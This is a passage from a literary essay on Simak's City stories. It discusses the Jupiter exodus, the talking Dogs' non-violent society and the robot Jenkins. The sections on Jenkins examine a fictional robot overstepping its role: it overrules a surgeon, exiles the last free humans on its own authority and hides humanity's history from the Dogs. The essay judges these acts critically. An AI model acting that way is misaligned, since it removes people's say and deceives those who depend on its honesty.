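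The word "always" in Sýkora's claim is also a problem. Jerome had a duty as a surgeon and a friend to save Juwain, and humanity stood to benefit, but he did not go. In "Desertion", Fowler risks five men for the sake of a planet before he reconsiders. In "The Simple Way", set many thousands of years after "Paradise", Jon Webster recommends poisoning the ants when Jenkins consults him. It is safer to make the narrower claim that characters Simak admires give up a world rather than kill, as the Dogs later do.

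### Extinction, emigration or improvement?

Tyler believes that he is watching "the end of the race itself", and Sýkora calls the exodus a voluntary extinction, but nobody has to die in "Paradise". After his conversion Fowler remembers who he is and why he came out. He recognises his dog, and they become closer friends and set off to explore Jupiter with more curiosity than either had before. Fowler also keeps a conscience, as his return shows. If these things make him the same man, then the others who go to Jupiter survive as well, and the exodus looks more like emigration than extinction.

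Emigrants, however, usually keep more of their old lives. Families who move to a new country go on speaking their old language for a while, cooking the old dishes and arguing about the old politics. The Lopers have no use for houses, medicine or written books, and they don't need a voice to speak. People who become Lopers give up the human body, and with it the projects that grew out of its needs and weaknesses. They are unlikely to finish a work of human architecture, or care much about a human symphony, when a waterfall makes better music. Tyler is right that the dreams of mankind end in this sense, although the people who had them live on and don't miss them.

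Fowler can become a man again because the dome has a converter and someone inside to work it. If everybody goes, nobody is left to change a Loper back, and the move becomes permanent. Nobody chooses this for the species. People go because Jupiter is better for each of them, just as their ancestors left the cities one family at a time. The few who stay in Geneva end up in a much emptier world than the one they chose to stay in.

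The strongest evidence that the change is an improvement is that those who have tried both lives choose the new one. All five of the lost men stay on Jupiter, and so does Towser. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both, and he used this test to rank a dissatisfied human being above a satisfied pig. Simak applies a similar test to human and Jovian life, and human life ranks lower.

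Fowler still believes that Jupiter is better after he becomes a man again and is back among human beings. This answers the objection that a Loper's preference is worth little because a Loper's brain might approve of being a Loper whether or not the life is better. His judgement may not be wholly independent, since he is remembering what he felt on Jupiter, but nobody else in the story has compared the two lives from both sides.

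The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the exodus as an escape from human limits and a kind of transcendence, as Fowler would. Tyler could accept that description and still grieve, because he is asking what becomes of humanity, and that question remains open even if each person is better off on Jupiter.

### Bostrom's posthuman and Nozick's machine

Sýkora compares Fowler's thoughts on Jupiter with a passage from *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Sýkora, Bostrom uses "posthuman" to mean a being whose health span, understanding or emotions go far beyond what humans can now reach, and argues that such a life could be extremely worthwhile. The two passages are very similar. Fowler finds "a world of beauty that even the dreamers of the Earth" had not imagined, while Bostrom's posthuman creates forms of beauty that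 people could never concretely dream of and shares with others thoughts that unimproved humans could not think.

They differ in how the person gets there. Bostrom's posthuman changes gradually. His language has grown out of English over the past century, he has invented new art forms, and he still listens to music, which is now as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. He can see how he developed from the life he used to lead. Fowler is a man when he enters a machine that turns him into a Loper. His knowledge pops into his head, and his music comes from a waterfall. Tyler's complaint about the end of human ideals and dreams is therefore much more serious for Simak's Lopers than for Bostrom's posthumans, who have kept their culture and added to it. A reader can be persuaded by Bostrom and still think that humanity would lose something by going to Jupiter.

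The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a different machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "experience machine" could give a person any experience he liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while he floated in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is no sort of person. Finally, the machine would confine us to a man-made reality with nothing deeper to discover.

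None of these reasons counts against Jupiter. Fowler and Towser really run across the planet, and their friendship is between two real minds. They have actually become quicker and more perceptive. The waterfall is real, and Loper senses show them more of it than human senses could. A person who refused Nozick's machine to stay in touch with reality would have a reason to go to Jupiter, since on Simak's premises the humans in the dome are the ones cut off from reality.

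The converter is closer to a second device that Nozick imagines, a transformation machine that would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be, as long as we remained ourselves. Nozick thought that even this would leave something out, because people also want to make a difference in the world. The Lopers are harder to defend on this point, because readers never learn what the emigrants did with their better minds. In "Desertion" Fowler is only beginning to learn what a Loper can know, and Simak never returns to Jupiter after "Paradise".

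The choice is also better informed than most large decisions. People who emigrate, marry or have children can't sense beforehand how it will feel, but the people in "Paradise" can sense how Jupiter felt to Fowler, who lived there. Their own feelings might still turn out differently. They also did not ask Joe to alter their minds, and since the philosophy obliges them to accept Fowler's knowledge as valid, a suspicious reader might wonder how freely they decide. Joe's explanation suggests that they can decide freely, because a person may grasp a viewpoint completely and still reject it. The people who stay behind seem to have done so.

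### Extinction through pleasure?

Sýkora calls the exodus a "hedonistic suicide" and thinks science may lend this idea some support. He cites the biochemist Ladislav Kováč, who argues in *Closing Human Evolution* (2015) that humans have entered the last phase of their biological evolution. In Sýkora's account of the argument, people are built to seek pleasure and need ever more of it to be satisfied. Kováč disagrees with Nozick and believes that most people would choose an agreeable virtual world over the real one. They would then pursue pleasure with the energy that earlier generations put into having children, and the species would die out. Kováč insists that this is a scientific reflection on humanity's future, not science fiction.

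It remains a conjecture, based on the guesses that most people would choose a convincing virtual world if offered one and that each generation would keep choosing it until humanity died out. A small minority who preferred children to pleasure could prove the prediction wrong, since their descendants would make up a growing share of the population.

It also describes a different ending from Simak's. Kováč's people stay on Earth and die out because they have stopped having children, whereas Simak's leave while they are alive and well. Kováč expects satisfaction to wear off, but after five years on Jupiter Fowler is still revolted by the thought of becoming human again. Pleasure is only part of what he has found there, since he talks mostly about what he can now see, understand and share with Towser.

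"Paradise" supports Kováč on one point, because nearly everyone goes to Jupiter once they know what life there feels like. But a few people stay in Geneva, presumably knowing just as well what they are turning down, and a thousand years later Jon Webster lives among their descendants.

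## How do the dogs become heirs, and how does their peaceful world work?

When nearly everyone leaves for Jupiter, Bruce Webster's talking dogs stay on Earth. In "Census", set long before the exodus, Bruce wanted a second thinking species to work beside humans, not to have the planet to itself.

### A second mind for humanity

Bruce explains his reasoning to the census taker, Richard Grant. Every dog has a personality and some intelligence, he says, and a thinking race needs nothing more to begin with. But dogs were held back because they couldn't talk and, since they couldn't walk erect, never developed hands. "But for speech and hands," Bruce says, "we might be dogs and dogs be men."

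Bruce Webster began with speech. A dog's tongue and throat are badly suited to it, so he used surgery and grafting. Vocabulary was less of a problem because, he says, many ordinary dogs already recognise a hundred words, and a hundred more would be enough to get by. For reading, he is trying out lenses that would let dogs see as people do. If the lenses fail, people will have to work out how a dog sees and print books to suit.

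He mentions no plan to make up for the dogs' lack of hands. Sýkora describes robots that do this as part of the same scheme, but those robots belong to the later stories. In the Astounding version of "Census", the only robot assigned to the dogs is Oscar, who bathes them and keeps them in order. Nathaniel, the dog who finds Grant in the woods, has to slip past Oscar to visit the guest room at night.

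To become a people, the dogs must have pups that are born able to talk. Grant asks whether the changes are passing to the next generation, and Bruce says it will take another twenty years to tell. Kelly sees an element here of Lamarckism, the discredited idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired in life. The German biologist August Weismann tested a version of this idea in the 1880s by cutting the tails off several generations of mice, but their young still grew tails of normal length.

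Coats writes instead that Bruce uses a genetic engineering technique called "boosting". That would explain how the dogs pass on speech, but it isn't what Bruce describes to Grant. Bruce does call surgery "an expedient at first", and he works with mutants, which is why he guesses that Grant's census is really about them. So he may be breeding from dogs born with better throats. The change does last, since the Dogs are still talking nearly twelve thousand years later.

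Bruce wants talking dogs because man has come this far alone. Two intelligent races would think differently and could check their ideas against each other, and the dogs might arrive at philosophies that no human could. The critic Robert J. Ewald, whom Simak Bibliography quotes in *Census*, traces the project to the family's guilt over Juwain's death. A talking dog might also supply new viewpoints, as Juwain would have done.

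This explains why Bruce forbids Nathaniel to think like a human being. He tells him that dog thoughts are just as good, and may be a lot better. A dog who copied human thinking would be no use for checking it. But Nathaniel is learning a human language in a human house, from a man who tells him what kind of thoughts to have. It is doubtful how separate his mind can remain under those conditions, and Bruce doesn't raise the question.

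### What Grant asks of Nathaniel

Simak modelled Nathaniel on his own Scottish terrier, Scootie, and dedicated the book to Scootie's memory, according to the blogger johnnypez9, who cites Simak's 1976 foreword. Nathaniel is friendly, boastful and eager to talk. He comes to Grant's room because Grant has talked to Bruce and Grandpa but not to him, "and I'm the one that found you". Grant invites him to sleep on the bed so that dogs and men can start their partnership as equals, but he offers him the foot of the bed, where a pet would sleep.

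Grant and Nathaniel meet again after Joe takes Juwain's notes and knocks Grant unconscious. Nathaniel, who has run away from home to join Grant, licks him awake. Grant fears that all of humanity may become as indifferent as Joe, perhaps in thousands of years and perhaps never. He sends Nathaniel back, telling him that if this happens, the dogs must "take the dream and keep it going" and pretend to be men. Nathaniel doesn't understand many of the words, but he promises that the dogs will tell their pups, who will tell their own.

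Grant never says what the dream is. Ewald takes it to be the dream of progress, which fits, since Grant has just been pleading with Joe about milestones and destiny. Grant's request conflicts with Bruce's rule, because Bruce wants dogs to think as dogs and Grant wants them to stand in for men. Bruce comes closer to getting his wish. The Dogs don't imitate men, and several of the scholars in the Notes doubt that men existed.

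Grant does choose the right animal for one part of the job. Joe has no need for approval, but Nathaniel has a strong one. He wants company and praise, and he worries when Grant is hurt. If humans lost their need for one another, dogs would be the most likely species to preserve it, since they have lived with people and wanted to please them for thousands of years. Grant himself thinks that dogs and men may find a common destiny because they dozed beside the same fires in the Stone Age, and that ants and men never will.

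### From the squirrel to the rabbit

Nathaniel is a hunter. His first act in the story is to chase a squirrel up a tree, and he asks if Grant wants to shoot it. When the squirrel escapes, he suggests they spend all the next day hunting. So the peaceful ways of the later Dogs don't come from an original gentleness toward other animals.

"Hobbies", set around the year 4000, opens with another little black dog, Ebenezer, chasing a rabbit that knows he means it no harm. The rabbit runs into a wolf, which kills it. Ebenezer feels sick. He scolds the wolf, although it can't understand him, and tells his small robot companion that they have nothing to fear, because the wolf belongs to a pack they fed the previous winter. The wolf lays the dead rabbit down and pushes it towards Ebenezer as a gift.

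Over some eighteen centuries the chase has turned into a game, and the Dogs have begun to feed predators. Coats describes them as starting to "civilize" the wolves. Their method resembles one account of how people first tamed the ancestors of dogs, by letting hungry wolves feed near their camps.

The emigrants to Jupiter left their robots behind, and robots now accompany the Dogs and serve as the hands that Bruce couldn't give them. Jenkins is in charge at Webster House. When Jon Webster visits from Geneva, he learns that the Dogs listen for creatures they call cobblies, which live in other worlds close to this one. Kelly quotes Jon's judgement that the Dogs are groping after truth "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance". Jon goes home and seals off Geneva.

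The Dogs fully become heirs only when Geneva is sealed. Bruce had made them able to speak, and the exodus had left them most of a planet and a workforce, but the people still in Geneva could have come back to take charge. Fletcher Vredenburgh, in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, reads the sealing as a sign that even harmless humans are too dangerous for the Dogs to live with. The people of Geneva are too bored and idle to conquer anyone, but Dogs used to pleasing the Websters might have given up their own line of thought as soon as a human offered them another. Bruce was trying to prevent this when he told Nathaniel not to think like a man.

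### The law and the feeding stations

Five thousand years later, in "Aesop", the Dogs have spread over the Earth, and most other animals can talk. johnnypez9 calls their society the Brotherhood of Beasts. Its written or traditional law, the Canons, forbids the destruction of any life, so feeding stations supply food to predators such as wolves and bears.

Two of the partly tamed predators, Lupus the wolf and Bruin the bear, talk about some recent killings. The killer turns out to be a cobbly, a weasel-like creature that has crossed over from its own world. The feeding stations have removed Lupus and Bruin's need to kill, but not their wish to. The peace therefore depends on a daily supply of food and on each animal's self-control, and even one killing is serious because it might remind the others of what they are missing.

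Speech must have helped the animals live in peace. A wolf who can talk can listen to reasons and make promises, instead of responding only to food or fear. Speech probably also changed how the animals saw one another, since it is harder to eat a rabbit that can ask you not to. But Simak doesn't make kindness depend on language, since Ebenezer grieves for a rabbit who couldn't speak to him.

It is less clear how the animals got their voices. If dogs needed throat surgery, wolves and bears would have needed something similar, and robots must have done any work that required hands. The Dogs would then have been repeating Bruce's experiment on a much larger scale, and it would again be unclear whether the young inherited the change.

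### Who feeds the carnivores?

In every account, robots work at the feeding stations, though Kelly adds that "mutant humans" work there too. That would be strange, since the mutant Joe laughs at the idea of doing anything for the human race, and it is hard to imagine other mutants feeding animals. Other summaries of the story don't mention mutants at the stations.

By the time of "The Simple Way", around the year 14,000, the carnivores eat meat substitutes grown in vats. This is Simak's best answer to the objection that feeding them requires killing other animals. A wolf can live without eating deer if something else supplies the same nutrients. The people of "City" had already learned to grow crops without soil, so vats are a believable next step.

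Scale is the harder problem. A wild wolf needs a few kilograms of meat a day, so a million wolves would need several thousand tonnes a day. The vats need raw materials and power, and someone has to repair them and carry their product to every forest on Earth all year. In "Aesop" Jenkins also gets a new body, so someone can still manufacture robots. The Dogs' world must depend on an industrial system that Simak barely describes.

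The law is hard to apply to smaller creatures. If it protects all animal life, it protects the worms and insects that robins largely live on. Either the robots feed every robin in the world, or robins regularly break the Canons and no one objects. Simak was writing a fable about a kingdom of beasts and probably had mammals and birds in mind. But in "The Simple Way," Jenkins never tells the Dogs that they could poison the ants, because he knows they would not accept it, and his silence makes sense only if the Dogs take the law literally.

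### What happens when nothing eats the rabbits

Simak recognizes that populations grow once predators stop killing, one of the better-reasoned parts of the cycle. Overpopulation is already a worry in "Aesop", and according to Vredenburgh the animal population is exploding in "The Simple Way". In response, the Dogs hold a lottery to decide which animals will leave to settle other worlds.

By simple arithmetic, the crisis should have come much sooner. "Hobbies" and "Aesop" are about five thousand years apart. In that time, a population growing by only 0.1 per cent a year would multiply almost 150 times, and one growing by 1 per cent would outgrow any planet. Rabbits can breed much faster than either. Something must have held the numbers down for most of those millennia. It could have been hunger or disease, which would mean that animals still died early after the Dogs had abolished killing.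 It could also have been the wild wolves, if the Dogs took thousands of years to win them all over, in which case the crisis resulted from their eventual success.

Emigration postpones overpopulation. If the animals keep doubling their numbers, they need two Earths after the first doubling and four after the next. The series of worlds may be endless, but the number of emigrants still has to grow with the population. Animals who can talk could agree to have fewer young, but that would be a greater imposition than the feeding stations, because the Dogs would be telling every other species how large its families should be.

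The new worlds may also be inhabited already. The Dogs know about them because they have heard the cobblies who live there, and the cobbly in "Aesop" is a killer. Settlers who have promised never to kill would be living beside such creatures or displacing them.

### The robots and Jenkins

Every part of this society needs robots. If they stopped work, Lupus the wolf and Bruin the bear would be hunting again within a week or so. The Dogs took over this way of life from the Websters, whose robots replaced serfs, and extended it to wolves and bears.

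The robots' consent is as uncertain as the animals'. Some of them, the "wild robots", live apart from the Dogs and pursue technical projects of their own, as the humans who made them did. So a robot can evidently live without a master, but it is unclear whether one who staffs a feeding station could leave. Kelly points out that the Dogs of the Notes believe they invented robots, because robots suit their needs so perfectly. He finds this clever and compares it with the belief that the universe exists for the sake of humans. The Dogs' belief is also convenient, because if they think they built the robots, they have no reason to ask how they came to have servants.

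The Dogs also depend on Jenkins, a robot who served the Webster family for generations. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as left behind to monitor the "forced Evolution" of the Dogs. Jon Webster shuts the humans up in Geneva so that the Dogs can develop without human influence, but he leaves the Dogs in the care of Jenkins, who still thinks as the Websters taught him to. If Jenkins taught the Dogs not to kill, their peace would be partly the Websters' work.

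At the end of "Aesop" Jenkins leaves Earth with the last free humans and stays away for five thousand years. When he returns, the Dogs are still refusing to kill. They have run their society without him for as long as they ran it with him between "Hobbies" and "Aesop". He may have helped to start their peace, but it doesn't need his supervision, although the Dogs have never had to keep it without the other robots.

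### Did the animals choose it?

When Grant asks what the dogs think of the experiment, Bruce answers that they are having the time of their lives. Nathaniel's behaviour supports this, since he is proud of his thoughts and eager to learn words. But nobody could have asked Nathaniel beforehand, because he couldn't have understood the question until Bruce operated on him. The same is true of every animal in the cycle that receives speech. They can approve of the change only after it has shaped them.

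The wolves had a little more say, since they could take the food in winter or leave it, and the wolf who gives Ebenezer the rabbit seems to be acting freely. But a starving animal has no real choice, and each winter of feeding makes it more dependent. Joe also used food to change the ants, which were as unable to refuse as the wolves. He fed them and kept them warm until they no longer had to hibernate. He did it for amusement and then kicked the anthill over, whereas the Dogs acted out of affection and stayed to look after the creatures they had changed.

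Not every animal is grateful for the Brotherhood. "The Simple Way" begins with Archie, a raccoon who would rather not belong to it and whom Simak calls a renegade. He still has his own robot, which suggests that the Dogs are tolerant.

The case for ending predation is that prey animals never agreed to be eaten. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *The Meat Eaters* (2010) that if people could end predation without causing greater harm, they would have a moral reason to do so, and he considered letting meat-eating species die out and replacing them with plant-eaters. The Dogs' solution is kinder to the wolves, who survive as a species and lose only the hunt. How much they lose depends on whether wolves value the chase or only the meal. Ebenezer's game with the rabbit suggests that some of the pleasure of the chase can survive without the killing.

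### What the Dogs got from humans and what was theirs

The dogs got speech and the idea of reading from Bruce. They got their robots from the emigrants, who no longer needed them.

The Dogs could already sense other worlds before surgery gave them speech. Long before anyone in the cycle uses the word "cobbly", Nathaniel boasts to Grant that dogs can see and hear things that men can't. He says people curse dogs for howling at night, but would be too frightened to move if they knew what the dogs were howling at. Grant suggests the word "psychic". Speech let dogs tell somebody about this ability, and later discuss it with one another and with robots until they had a theory. In "Aesop", as Kelly summarises it, Dogs and robots conclude that the past doesn't exist and that each moment is a separate world in a series. Jenkins, whose new body has a telepathic sense, learns how to cross from one world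 to the next by reading a cobbly's mind.

The Dogs may have learned that a society can live without violence from humans, who had stopped killing one another by the time of "Paradise," or from Jenkins. But the human ban on killing protected only humans. In "Census" Dave Baxter's wife serves squirrel dumplings, and nobody at the Webster house minds if the dogs go hunting. The Dogs extended the ban to rabbits and robins, which no human in the cycle had thought of doing. Sýkora concludes that the Dogs go on fulfilling ideals that humans never reached. They also broadened this one, perhaps because they had been animals among people and knew what it was like to depend on the goodwill of a stronger species.

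### Sirius, uplift and the post-dog

In the year "Census" appeared, the British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon published *Sirius*, about a sheepdog with a human mind. A physiologist, Thomas Trelone, produces Sirius by giving a hormone to the dog's mother during pregnancy, and raises him with his own daughter, Plaxy. Sirius can talk, but only people who know him well understand him, and he suffers from having no hands. No other dog is his equal, and he struggles with a wildness that his intelligence can't remove. He kills a man, and people hunt him down and shoot him.

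Stapledon's dog lacks nearly everything that makes the Dogs' peace possible. He has no companions of his own kind and no robot to act as his hands, and he lives among humans who fear him. Simak gives the Dogs both companions and robots, and removes the humans. Compared with *Sirius*, the City stories seem more like an account of the conditions in which an altered animal could live well than a claim that dogs are naturally better than people.

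In David Brin's Uplift series, which began with *Sundiver* (1980), almost every intelligent species in the galaxy was given intelligence by an older one and in return must serve it for up to a hundred thousand years. Humans have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins and treat them more generously than custom requires, but they still control which chimpanzees may breed. Simak's Dogs serve nobody, because the people who altered them have left, and they don't ask the wolves and bears to serve them.

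Sýkora calls the Dogs "post-dogs" and cites the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's essay *How to Become a Post-Dog* (2017), which discusses animals in transhumanism, the movement that hopes to take human beings beyond their present limits. Unlike the people who became Lopers, who gave up the human body all at once and kept their memories, the Dogs kept the canine body and changed over thousands of years. Nathaniel still has fleas and wants to catch the squirrel. By the year 9000, the Dogs have a law against catching squirrels, and the squirrels can probably talk.

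## What does Jenkins preserve of humanity, and what does he hide?

After Bruce Webster gave the dogs speech, Jenkins raised them. Jenkins first appears in "Huddling Place" as the family's household robot, and in "Epilog" he is still at Webster House, long after the last Webster has left. He remains a servant, but what he serves changes. In "Aesop" his sense of what he owes the Websters leads him to take the last free humans off the Earth.

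### From butler to guardian

Simak had already named a robot Jenkins in "Earth for Inspiration", a 1941 magazine story. In the City stories, Jenkins begins as a butler loyal to one family. When men come to take his master, Jerome Webster, to Mars, he sends them away without asking Jerome. He doesn't hide this, and later mentions the visitors to Jerome as though he had simply done his duty. In later stories he makes larger decisions alone and says much less about them.

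In Black Gate, Fletcher Vredenburgh sees Jenkins, the "robot-butler", as already the guardian he later becomes, running the human household as he will one day run the society of the Dogs. Jenkins moves from one role to the other because the household empties. After the exodus to Jupiter he has a house to look after but nobody to wait on, and the dogs are still there. With them he takes over two human projects, Bruce's experiment and the promise Richard Grant got from Nathaniel to keep the human dream going. Neither Bruce nor Grant said what should happen if there were no humans left worth working with.

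### Jon Webster closes the city

That situation arises in "Hobbies", a thousand years after the exodus. In Ewald's account, which Simak Bibliography reprints under *Hobbies*, five thousand people still live in Geneva. Government, law, commerce, religion and even the family have disappeared, and people fill their time with hobbies. Ewald blames the Juwain philosophy for their loss of purpose. That makes some sense, since a person who feels the force of everyone else's views may see little reason to fight for his own, though comfort alone might have had the same effect.

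Jon Webster is writing a history of Geneva and thinks his life is useless. His former wife, Sara, has decided to take the Sleep, a state of suspended animation, hoping to wake in a better age. His son Tom has gone to live off the land in the woods.

Jon then visits the old house. Jenkins is now about two thousand years old, and he and the Dogs are delighted to serve a Webster again. The Dog Ebenezer cures Jon's warts by psychic power. Jenkins tells Jon about the cobblies that the Dogs listen for, the mutants shut up in their castles, and the robots who are building machines for a purpose nobody knows. He then asks for human beings to lead the Dogs and robots again, because he thinks they need this leadership to create the civilisation they want, based on the brotherhood of animals.

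Jenkins has managed without human beings for a thousand years, and the Dogs in his care have developed an idea that no human society had. Yet he is ready to hand everything over to the first Webster who comes to the door, a man who can find nothing worth doing in his own city. Jenkins's loyalty to the family now endangers the Dogs more than any ill will in Geneva could, because they would probably follow a human leader if Jenkins told them to.

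Jenkins asks Jon for the partnership that Bruce wanted, but Jon refuses. He decides that the Dogs can have their own thoughts only without it, and thinks the new civilisation "must not be tainted by the stale breath of man's thinking". He goes back to Geneva, sets off the mechanism that cuts the city off from the world, and enters the Sleep for eternity.

To Jon's credit, he makes no exception for himself. He could have stayed at the house as an honoured guest and told himself that one Webster living modestly would do no harm. But he also shuts in five thousand people without asking them. His only authority is that he knows where the switch is, since Geneva has no government left to permit or forbid it.

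Jon also deprives the rest of the city of work that matters. He has found some in a single visit to the Dogs, and he makes sure that nobody else can follow him to it. Some of the others might have come as helpers, but people who have gone without a purpose for a thousand years would probably have thrown themselves into this one and soon taken it over. Jon's fear is sensible even if his neighbours are harmless. His low opinion of mankind is less well founded, because he bases it on a few thousand idle people descended from those who turned down Jupiter.

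The seal does not shut in every human. Jon's son Tom was living in the woods, and Coats says that the people in "Aesop" descend from those left outside. Jon either forgot Tom or thought that a few people outside would do no harm.

### The bow and the robin

"Aesop" takes place five thousand years later. The Dogs have nearly forgotten what human beings were, and Mark R. Kelly, also in Black Gate, notes that they now call any human a "webster". They have named a whole species after the one family Jenkins worked for, which shows how much of their knowledge came through him. Jenkins has a new body, meant to help him serve the few websters who remain.

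One of them is a boy named Peter, who reinvents the bow and accidentally kills a robin while trying it out. Ower points out that the wolf Lupus then offers to kill Fatso, a squirrel, before Fatso can tell the Dogs, and eats the robin to get rid of the evidence. Later Lupus advises Peter to run away and make things as hard as possible for Jenkins and the Dogs. Peter decides to own up and take the consequences.

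Lupus's readiness to kill a witness supports one of Ower's harsher judgements. Ower says the Dogs rely on wardens and spies to keep the other animals from killing, and so have produced hypocrisy instead of virtue. He compares their methods to those of a police state. Jenkins learns something similar when he reads a weasel's mind and finds "Blood hunger and fear". Unlike Peter, who killed without wanting to, the weasel wants to kill but doesn't because it is afraid of the Dogs.

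Jenkins thinks a human being has brought killing back into the world. Unlike a weasel, a creature that can invent a bow can invent something worse. The carnivores are tired of behaving themselves, and a clever human with a weapon might give them a leader. Ower thinks such an alliance would quickly destroy everything the Dogs have worked for.

Then Peter meets the cobbly that has been killing and terrifying animals in the forest. He stands up to it and wins, and Jenkins, who has just been despairing of mankind, admires a courage ready "to take on hell itself". Through a body that was meant for looking after human beings, Jenkins reads in the cobbly's mind how to cross between worlds, and he uses the method to take the free humans away. Ower points out that the cobblies worked it out because they needed new hunting grounds. Jenkins therefore uses a predator's method to protect a peaceful world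 from human violence.

Ower finds two meanings in the fight. Peter can be the hero of an old myth who kills a monster that gentler creatures could not have faced, which would make the Dogs' refusal of violence inadequate to their world. Or the cobbly can stand for the savagery in Peter himself, which he will never defeat, and Jenkins is right to send him away. Combining the two, Ower suggests that Peter's courage draws on the same anger and hatred that make him dangerous, so the worst in human beings can't be separated from the best.

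If Ower is right, Jenkins can't pass on human ideals while leaving out human brutality, because courage at least would be lost. Other stories in the cycle give reasons to doubt this. Kent Fowler needed courage to follow five lost men out onto Jupiter, and he hated nobody. Tyler Webster needed a different kind of courage to decide against killing Fowler. Anger may have helped Peter against the cobbly, but people in these stories can be brave without it.

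### Was he right to send them away?

The first argument for Jenkins is that he decides against his own wishes. He has wanted to serve Websters for seven thousand years, and in "Hobbies" he begged one to take charge. He doesn't kill anyone or lock anyone up, and he goes into exile with the people he is exiling. He also leaves the Dogs to themselves. This finishes what Jon began, because Jenkins himself had learned to think in a human house.

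Jenkins can also see further ahead than anyone else. Humans took tens of thousands of years to get from the bow to the atomic bomb, so the danger would seem very remote to a boy or a dog. Jenkins is already seven thousand years old and can reasonably plan for a disaster that no one else alive will see. By the time it became obvious to the Dogs, they would be unable to stop it.

But Jenkins has little evidence against human beings. A boy, Peter, killed one bird by accident. In the five thousand years since Geneva closed, humans and Dogs had shared the Earth, and the Brotherhood had grown up around the people Jon left outside. In the same scene, Lupus behaves much worse than Peter by proposing a murder, yet nobody exiles the wolves. Jenkins can answer that wolves will never make bombs, but then he is punishing Peter for his abilities.

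Jenkins also knows that people can stop killing one another, because he lived through Tyler Webster's time, when they had stopped. None of the Websters he is shown serving kills a human being. Peter has broken only the Dogs' wider rule against killing, which also protects robins. He had no problem to solve when he shot the robin, and the only character in the scene who proposes killing as a solution is a wolf, although Sýkora takes "Aesop" to show that people have an inherent habit of solving problems by killing.

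A single accident would hardly justify moving one family, let alone a species. Peter was prepared to face the Dogs' judgement, and they might have forgiven him, banned the bow or set a warden over him, as they did with the other animals. But before they can decide, Jenkins removes every free human being for what Peter did.

Jenkins bases his authority for the exile on his own idea of what the Websters would have wanted if they had been wiser. He might have claimed it from Jon Webster, the last human to decide anything for mankind, but Jon's reasons don't quite fit. Jon wanted to stop people from leading the Dogs and thinking for them, and the websters of "Aesop", a handful of animals among many, do neither. Bruce couldn't have authorised the exile either, because he wanted the two species to live together. By now Jenkins is loyal to human beings as they ought to have been, and he finds the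 Dogs closer to that ideal than Peter is.

Yet Peter comes close to the same ideal. He tells the truth when a lie would be easier, accepts responsibility for a death he didn't intend, and risks his life against a creature that has been killing his neighbours. Jenkins could hardly have found a better example of the best in the Websters. Ower also observes that only a human in "Aesop" can deal with the cobbly, so losing the humans removes a danger but also the Dogs' one effective protector.

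Sýkora sees the exile as a fresh start and suggests that it could be repeated whenever human history came full circle, so that with an infinite number of worlds the human race could last for ever. But each new beginning would end in the same way, and somebody like Jenkins would have to find the next world. The stories don't support this hope either, because the humans Jenkins takes away eventually die out.

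Jenkins could not have known that, and he may still have been right that people and Dogs should live apart. He had much less reason to decide it alone, and he could have put the case to both sides. He probably didn't because he knew what the Dogs would say. They came from a long line of animals who loved the Websters, and would surely have asked them to stay.

### What he keeps to himself

Vredenburgh says that by the end of the book only Jenkins knows the truth about how men fell and dogs rose. This is partly because he outlived everyone else. But he could have told the Dogs what he knew at any time in those thousands of years, and if they had heard it from an eyewitness, they would not have needed to wonder whether Man was a myth.

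Jenkins's silence is consistent with Jon's wish to keep human thinking away from the Dogs. The Dogs can't imitate wars they have never heard of, but neither they nor the websters can learn from them. Peter has to invent the bow for himself, so evidently nobody has told him what his ancestors did with it. Jenkins is the only one on Earth who could have told him, from memory, why he should put it down. Instead, he lets the websters grow up without a history and then treats their first weapon as proof that they can't change.

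The concealment also protects Jenkins from contradiction, because nobody can tell him that he has misjudged human beings if nobody else remembers them. The boy Peter is more honest than Jenkins, his guardian. Peter admits to killing a robin, while Jenkins, who thinks Peter unfit to live among the Dogs, later keeps even Jon Webster's advice on how to stop the ants from them.

Jenkins encourages human ideals in the Dogs, keeps the memory of humanity to himself and takes the human descendants away. The Dogs don't know that a robot chose what they would hear about the Websters.

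### The faithful servant

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Jenkins "excellently depicted" but finds his behaviour in the earlier stories "uncomfortably Stepin Fetchit-like". Stepin Fetchit was the stage name of Lincoln Perry, a Black American actor who became famous around 1930 for playing slow, mumbling, lazy servants. His films invited white audiences to laugh at this demeaning stereotype of Black people.

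The comparison is only partly fair, because Jenkins is neither lazy nor stupid and runs the household better than its owners could. He is more like the English butler of stage comedy. But his contentment is troubling, as the Encyclopedia suggests. Jenkins does a serf's work on Jerome's estate, and Simak writes him as wanting nothing for himself and delighted whenever he has a Webster to wait on. American readers of the 1940s knew this figure well from fiction and films about the old South, where the loyal servant's devotion helped to excuse the master.

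According to Ower, Jenkins refers in "Aesop" to Walt Disney's *Song of the South*, released the year before the story. In the film an old Black man, Uncle Remus, tells a white boy tales about talking animals on a Georgia plantation. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People protested at the time that the film made relations between master and slave look idyllic. Jenkins, too, is an old servant at the big house who looks after the young and lives among talking animals. Ancient tradition held that Aesop was a slave, so Simak's title fits Jenkins as well as the animals, whether or not Simak intended it.

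Some later writers on Perry have defended his character as a trickster who gets out of work by pretending not to understand orders. Jenkins is a little like this. He is always polite, and he usually gets what he thinks best. In 2117 he overrules a surgeon while calling him "sir", and in "Aesop" he gets rid of the human race while looking after it. He never needs to rebel because his masters depend on him so completely that he can decide their future while still thinking of himself as their servant.

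Jenkins remembers the Websters with a loyal servant's affection and some sorrow, so the family's hopes survive in better condition than the family did. Telling the story through him also makes it easy to overlook him as a possible heir. Robots did the work on the Websters' estates and now do it for the Dogs, and Jenkins has been responsible for the Earth's future for longer than any human government was. By any ordinary standard of service or experience, the robots have as good a claim to the planet as the Dogs, but Jenkins never makes that claim, and nobody seems to think of making it for him.

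### Robots without masters

When their owners left for Jupiter, the wild robots went off into the countryside, and by "Hobbies" they are building machines that Jenkins can't explain. By the time of "The Simple Way", according to Vredenburgh, they are exploring the universe by rational means. They later leave for the stars in ships, and some return in "Epilog" to invite Jenkins to join their work.

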